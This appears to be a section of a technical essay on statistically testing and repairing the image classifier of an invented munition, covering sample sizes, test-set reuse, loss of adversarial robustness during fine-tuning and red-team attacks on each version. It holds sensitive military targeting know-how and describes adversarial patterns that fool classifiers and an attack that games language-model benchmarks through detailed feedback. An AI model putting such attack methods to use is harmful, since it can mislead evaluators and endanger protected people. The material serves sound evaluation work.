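*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from simulations and tests of varying realism, with enemy target detection as its example. It also warns that results from controlled tests may not match performance in operations. Live tests can check for this, but a small sample reliably reveals only common discrepancies. If testers fly 300 live encounters and B behaves exactly as it did on the bench in all of them, its behavior on the bench and the aircraft could still differ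 in up to 1% of encounters, ten times the limit in the claim. The 300 encounters would have a 95% chance of revealing a discrepancy that affects 1% of encounters, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%.

The argument for using recordings therefore depends mainly on engineering. Testers have to feed the same raw sensor data through the same software, on the same type of processor that the munition carries.

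### How a clean result can mislead

**Correlated frames.** Suppose testers count 3,000 video frames as 3,000 trials, but the frames come from 300 encounters with ten frames each. If the correlation between errors in the same encounter is 0.9, the frames are worth about

$$\frac{3{,}000}{1+(10-1)\times 0.9} \approx 330$$

independent trials, and the upper bound is about 0.9% instead of 0.1%. It is simpler and safer to count each encounter once, and to call it a failure if B nominates the protected vehicle in any frame.

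Separate encounters can also be correlated. If testers stage all 3,000 encounters with the same six ambulances, they learn little about any others. Suppose B always nominates one design that makes up 5% of ambulances. There is a 74% chance that six ambulances chosen at random would include none of that design, and B could then pass with no failures despite a true failure rate of 5%.

The sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose testers make all their recordings between spring and autumn, but a quarter of the munition's missions will be in winter. If B nominates protected vehicles in 0.5% of winter encounters, those errors alone bring its overall rate to 0.125%. More recordings from the same months wouldn't reveal these errors.

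The distribution can also change while a sequential test is running. Balachandran's intervals were almost always correct when the distribution stayed the same, but they missed the changing average in 6.4% of tests with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts. Starting a new interval at regular points largely fixed the problem for gradual change, but sudden bursts still caused errors in 6.5% of intervals.

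Testers who sample only where they already know of flips can miss failures elsewhere. Suppose the footage used to compare A and B contained no snow, and the testers found flips in fog and ran all their new trials there. Snow makes up 10% of the profile, and B nominates protected vehicles in 2% of snowy encounters. That alone gives B twice the permitted failure rate. The trials in fog can't reveal this, but a random sample of 3,000 encounters from the profile would include about 300 in snow and almost certainly include at least one of these failures.

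A subtler version of this mistake is to choose which inputs to label after seeing signs of trouble. Balachandran's example is reviewing an input because a user complained. For the munition, testers might label the scenes that operators reported. Those reports are worth investigating, but they shouldn't count towards an estimate of how often B fails.

### A written test plan for B

The following plan is for the invented munition. The testers and developers agree on these terms before anyone runs B on the test data:

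- **Claim.** B makes fewer than one wrong nomination per thousand random encounters with protected vehicles, at 95% confidence.
- **Version.** The weights, thresholds, image processing and onboard processor are those that the munition will carry. Any change ends the test.
- **Trial.** One encounter is one trial, however many frames it contains. A wrong nomination at any point is a failure.
- **Data.** An independent agent holds the recordings. The developers learn whether B passed each stage, but they don't see the images.

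| Stage | Material | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening replay | Random clips of all vehicles, run through A and B | 4,950 clips, with labels only for disagreements | Reject B if the upper bound on its added error rate is 0.5 points or more |
| 2. Acceptance replay | New recordings of random encounters with protected vehicles | 6,294 encounters | Accept at most two wrong nominations |
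| 3. Target replay | Recordings of random encounters with real targets, run through A and B | 4,950 encounters | The upper bound on B's added rate of missed targets is below 0.5 points |
| 4. Live flights | Random encounters with protected vehicles, using munitions without warheads | 300 encounters, plus any that a replay leaves unresolved | Accept no wrong nominations and no unexplained differences from the bench |

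The screening replay uses existing footage and about a hundred labels, so a bad version can fail before anyone spends much money. If B nominates a protected vehicle at this stage, the developers should consider withdrawing B even if it passes the screening.

The acceptance replay supports the claim. It uses new recordings because A's old ones can't reveal weaknesses that B inherited. An ordinary aircraft carrying the munition's camera can record many vehicles in one flight. But the testers have to draw the places, times and weather at random from the operational profile, and use many different vehicles. They can add recordings in fog or snow, but should count those separately.

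If B would have steered differently from the aircraft in 1% of the acceptance replay, the testers would have about 63 unresolved encounters to fly live. They should count any they can't fly as failures. At ten live encounters a day, the 363 flights would take 37 days, whereas flying all 6,294 encounters live would take 630 days.

B has to pass every stage, so the extra stages make it harder for a good version to pass without making it easier for a bad one. Counting only wrong nominations, a version with a true rate of 0.01% has about a 94% chance of passing both the acceptance replay and the 300 random live flights. At 0.03%, the chance is about 65%. If the developers expect a rate near 0.03%, they could plan for 10,511 recorded encounters with five allowed failures, which would raise that chance to about 82%.

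If B makes a third wrong nomination in the acceptance replay, B fails and the test stops. Any repair creates a new version, and the developers now know something about the recordings that B failed on.

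## Keeping both claims true of one version through repeated repairs

Suppose version B fails its acceptance replay. The developers collect more natural images of ambulances and vans, fine-tune B on them, and produce version C. C will probably nominate fewer ambulances than B when no opponent interferes. But the fine-tuning also changed the weights that made B hard to fool, so C may have lost some of B's robustness. If the developers respond by hardening C, the errors on natural images could return in version D. A programme could repeat this cycle several times, with each version doing well on one test and badly on the other.

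### How a repair can undo the hardening

Fine-tuning on natural images can destroy robustness. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues fine-tuned hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers for 12 passes over 40,000 images. One method they tried was positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues designed to prevent negative flips. It uses only natural images. In the worst case, clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 94.7% while robust accuracy fell from 59.4% to 16.0%. A developer who tested only on natural images would have seen the gain and missed the loss. Over ten such experiments, clean accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points and robust accuracy fell by an average of 15.1 points.

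In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked how robustness changes during fine-tuning. They studied 231 image models, seven fine-tuning strategies and six datasets, and measured adversarial robustness on five of the datasets. On Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

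Updating only the network's bias terms gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness on the two simplest datasets. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules inside the network, did best on the three harder ones. Updating every weight and updating only the last layer both did worse than average. On the sixth dataset, the researchers tested models on unfamiliar kinds of natural image, such as sketches, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. A tester who checked C only on such images could therefore miss a loss of adversarial robustness.

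These results are weaker evidence about B than those of Angioni and colleagues, because the models started without adversarial training and the attack limit was only 1/255. They are still a good reason to attack several snapshots during a repair, since the last one may be much less robust than an earlier one.

Further adversarial training can also reduce robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust snapshot from a training run with the last one. The last one was no longer robust on 10.2% of test images with standard adversarial training and 7.3% with TRADES, though it still classified the natural images correctly. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model against one attack after another lowered the sum of its robust accuracies. Developers who patch C against the red team's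 latest attack may therefore make it vulnerable to an older one.

### Robustness negative flips

Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide new weaknesses just as clean accuracy hides new errors. Angioni and colleagues define a robustness negative flip as an input for which no attack within the limit fools the old version, but at least one fools the new version. They craft the attacks separately against each version.

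Replacing one hardened model with a more robust one still produced these flips on roughly 2% to 6% of the 2,000 test images. In one case, the new model lost robustness on 126 images and gained it on 144 others, which raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. For the munition, that would be a bad exchange if the 126 images showed ambulances and the 144 showed lorries.

To reduce both kinds of negative flip, the researchers developed robustness-congruent adversarial training. It uses the usual attack loop but trains the new model on three aims, with weights that add up to one. The new model should classify the attacked image correctly, stay close to the outputs of the hardened model it started from, and stay close to the old model's outputs where the old model classifies the attacked image correctly.

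The table compares repairs of the model that lost the most robustness in the experiments above. Both kinds of flip are measured against an older hardened model.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 59.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Positive-congruent training on natural images | 94.7% | 16.0% | 1.1% | 40.4% |
| The same method on attacked images | 91.2% | 53.0% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
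| Robustness-congruent training | 88.2% | 59.6% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Over the ten experiments, robustness-congruent training raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points on average and lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points. It reduced robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points, or fewer than four images per experiment, and increased them in three of the ten. It therefore seems mainly useful for repairing some natural errors without much loss of robustness.

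The munition's developers could train C starting from B, with A as the old model, but the researchers tested only old models that were already hardened, and A is not. A might classify an attacked image correctly only because the attack was crafted against C. The training would then make C more like A, which an attack tailored to it can easily fool.

### Results from different versions

A programme under pressure might list the best results of two versions under the munition's name in one briefing. Version A made no wrong nominations in 3,000 random encounters, and version B resisted most of the red team's attacks. Both results are true, but no munition has both properties. An attacker can fool a munition carrying version A into nominating an ambulance, and a munition carrying version B has failed its natural test.

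The mistake is harder to notice when the versions share the same weights. For example, testers might use a higher nomination threshold in the attacks than in the random trials, or switch off a slow purification filter for the random trials. Carrying both A and B and switching between them doesn't solve the problem either, because the switch becomes part of the version, and an opponent who can trigger it can choose which model to face.

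Both claims need evidence from the same version. The developers and testers could work as follows:

1. Before the repair, separate the development data from the test data. The development data should include natural images, attacked images, and attacks by people who will not take part in the final test.
2. Tune C on the development data until it meets both targets with some margin.
3. Freeze C, including its thresholds and image processing, and record a digital fingerprint of the files.
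4. Attack the frozen version.
5. Run the natural acceptance test on the same files.
6. Check the fingerprint again, and report both results together.

Running the attacks first saves acceptance recordings, because testers can reject a version that does badly against them before using any recordings. Requiring C to pass both tests doesn't weaken the natural test, because a version with a failure rate of 0.1% still has at most a 5% chance of passing it, whatever happens in the attacks.

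| Natural test | Attack test | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Field this version, within the profile and threat model that the tests covered. Make no further changes before delivery. |
| Pass | Fail | Keep the natural claim and drop the adversarial one. Harden the model again, narrow the threat model or restrict use. |
| Fail | Pass | Look for similar errors in the development data and repair them using attacked images as well as natural ones. Run both tests on the new version. |
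| Fail | Fail | Return to the last accepted version. Look for a fault that could explain both failures, such as a wrong threshold, before trying another repair. |

A version can fail the natural test through bad luck. One with a true rate of wrong nominations of 0.03%, well within the limit, has a 29% chance of failing the test that allows two. The programme may test the same version again on fresh encounters, but the retest counts as another attempt.

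### The cost of repeated attempts

A version with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test of 2,995 encounters. If the developers submit three such versions, each with fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.05)^3 = 14\%$$

With ten versions, it is 40%.

The buyer needs to know how likely the whole process is to end with a bad version, because this programme will keep submitting versions until one passes and then field that one. This answers the objection that each version is a separate product, and that nobody makes an aircraft's acceptance test stricter because a different aircraft failed.

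Testers can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it equally between the planned attempts. For $k$ attempts, each zero-failure test then needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/k)}{\ln(0.999)}$$

encounters, rounded up.

| Attempts planned | Encounters per attempt | Total if all are used | Chance that a version with a true rate of 0.03% passes one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 41% |
| 2 | 3,688 | 7,376 | 33% |
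| 3 | 4,093 | 12,279 | 29% |
| 5 | 4,603 | 23,015 | 25% |
| 10 | 5,296 | 52,960 | 20% |

As the number of planned attempts increases, the number of encounters needed for each test rises slowly, but each test also becomes more likely to reject a good version. If the programme planned three attempts and every version had a true rate of 0.03%, there would be a 35% chance that all three failed. Allowing two wrong nominations per test would reduce that chance to 7%, but would require about 7,750 encounters per attempt.

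When the number of attempts isn't known in advance, a programme can give each attempt a smaller share of the risk than the last. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a schedule to test AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The shares are a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, and never add up to more than one. With these shares, the first three attempts at the munition's zero-failure test would take about 3,700, 4,800 and 5,500 encounters.

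### Why reusing the recordings is worse

These figures assume fresh encounters for every attempt. Because recordings are expensive, the developers may want to test C on the same encounters they used for B. Suppose B's true rate of wrong nominations is 0.2%, and it fails six of 3,000 encounters for six unrelated reasons. The developers then train C to get those six right, and C will probably pass the same test. But the six scenes were a small sample of all the rare scenes that B gets wrong, so C's true rate may still be close to 0.2%. On fresh encounters, a version with that rate would pass only about one time in 400.

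The same thing can happen without anyone training on the test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data with random labels, so no classifier could truly be right more than half the time. They split the data into a training set and a test set of 10,000 examples each, with 10,000 meaningless measurements per example. They kept the measurements that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test set because they had used that set to choose the measurements.

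Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the test set. If a result is about the same on the training and test sets, the analyst gets only a confirmation. Otherwise, the analyst gets the test result with random noise added. Thresholdout prevented the false gain in the experiment, but it is much too coarse for the munition. The experiment used a threshold of four percentage points. The method's precision is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 1.8 points for 3,000 recordings, compared with a limit of 0.1%.

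Hiding everything except the verdict is more practical. Renggli and colleagues show that developers can submit several versions to one test set if they hear only "fail" and the testers replace the set as soon as a version passes. While the set is in use, the developers learn only that every version so far has failed, so their next version can't depend on anything else about the test data. The usual correction for the number of attempts is then enough. An independent agent could test up to three versions of the munition's classifier on the same 4,093 recordings, instead of collecting 12,279. Afterwards, the testers could give the used recordings to the developers as development data.

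This fails if the agent mentions that C had trouble in snow. The developers must find the causes of failure in their own data, which may be slow. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) similarly recommends using a test set once or hiding it completely from the developers, but acknowledges that both are often impractical.

Developers must also submit one version at a time. If they submitted eight variants of C and the testers kept the best, that would count as eight attempts. Sun and colleagues ran 200 rounds of automated changes to a classifier, with up to eight candidates per round and the same test set throughout. With competing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. Their method, which reports only whether a change is accepted and corrects for every possible history of decisions, including acceptances, accepted no false improvements. Its final classifiers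 were almost as good as the best from the other methods.

### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring. Researchers have tuned models against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new images collected by closely repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. The researchers conclude that accuracy fell probably because the new images were slightly harder.

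One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to give similar answers, so trying many of them exploits less of the test set's random variation than trying very different ones would.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of reusing test images. For each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures, they repeatedly tried 30 random training settings and used the test images to choose the best one. This inflated accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points compared with choosing on separate images, but it didn't change how the architectures ranked.

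For the munition, however, the ranking isn't enough, because the acceptance claim concerns an absolute failure rate. An inflation of 0.08 to 0.18 points is about as large as the 0.1% that the claim allows. Random search is also a mild form of reuse, as Fregonara and colleagues point out. Developers who study individual failures can adapt to the test much more closely.

Reusing a test set is riskier when developers receive detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that a test set may have to be far larger when developers receive results on many criteria instead of one. Allouah and Duchi also deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks. With feedback on separate tasks, the attacker's model ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% for feedback on a single overall score.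 They did not establish how often ordinary development would cause such errors. For the munition, testers should break down errors by vehicle, weather and range on development data, and withhold any such breakdown of the acceptance recordings from developers.

Even a carefully copied test can differ in difficulty from the original, as the accuracy drops that Recht and colleagues found suggest, so C might pass because its recordings were easier than B's. Testers can check by running B on the new recordings too. If B also passes, they should find out whether B was unlucky the first time or the new sample no longer matches the operational profile.

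### Attacking each new version

Replaying the red team's old attacks on C is a useful quick check, because C fails at once if any of them still works within the threat model. But if none works, C may still be no more robust than B. The red team tuned those attacks to B's weights, and even a small change to the weights can stop them from working. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transfer very unevenly from one model to another.

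A renewed attack test should therefore include:

- New attacks computed from C's own gradients, with the same limit and at least as many steps and restarts as the attacks on B.
- Searches that start from the patterns that fooled A or B, since a small adjustment may make them work again.
- Patterns crafted against A and B without access to C. An opponent who had recovered an older munition could use these.
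- Work by people who know what the developers changed and can look for weaknesses in the repair itself.

The red team should spend as much effort attacking C as it did attacking B. If it attacked B for three weeks and C for two days, C's higher robust accuracy might reflect only the shorter search. Testers should also compare the two versions image by image to find robustness negative flips among protected vehicles. If the threat model includes painted patterns, the red team will have to design and paint new ones for C, which could take longer than the natural replay.

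Attacks also become less informative as the developers learn about them. Once C has been trained on the red team's attack patterns, its resistance to those patterns is weak evidence that it resists others. Testers can't correct for this by dividing a 5% risk between attempts, because nobody knows the chance that a search will miss a weakness. Instead, they can keep some attack methods secret until the final test or bring in a new team to run it.

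### When to stop repairing

Before its first repair attempt, the programme should decide how many attempts to allow. The limit has to come first because the size of each natural test depends on it, and because a programme that has failed three times will always have a fourth version that looks promising. If every attempt fails, the programme has several options.

The developers could **accept a weaker adversarial claim** by hardening the model to 2/255 instead of 4/255. This might preserve much more clean accuracy, since Lechner and colleagues' gesture classifier lost far less at 1/255 than at 2/255. Some robustness may be a real improvement on A, which the red team fooled with small changes. But 4/255 was already far smaller than the changes an opponent could make with paint. There will also be pressure to define the threat model as whatever the latest version happens to withstand. The new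 version would need both tests, and its users would need to know which attacks the claim no longer covers.

If most of C's wrong nominations happen in towns, commanders could restrict its use to open country or require an operator to approve every nomination. This is quick, and it may prevent the worst errors while development continues. But testers would need new random trials from the restricted profile. If they only removed the failed encounters in towns from the old results, they would be choosing the conditions after seeing them. Even for A, which had no failures, a subset of 600 encounters in open country would support only an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. Commanders may also relax the restrictions in a war, especially if no other munition is available.

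**Reverting to A** may cause less harm than using B or C if opponents rarely attack the classifier, and A has the strongest evidence on natural inputs. It makes most sense where the opponent has little technical skill or cannot place patterns on vehicles. But an opponent who discovers A's weakness can use it repeatedly, so a low rate of past attacks is weak evidence that future attacks will be rare. Reverting also requires the programme to withdraw any claim of robustness it made for B.

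A programme that reverts to A can still gain some protection by adding a detector that only cancels suspicious nominations, because this need not invalidate the claim about A's wrong nominations.
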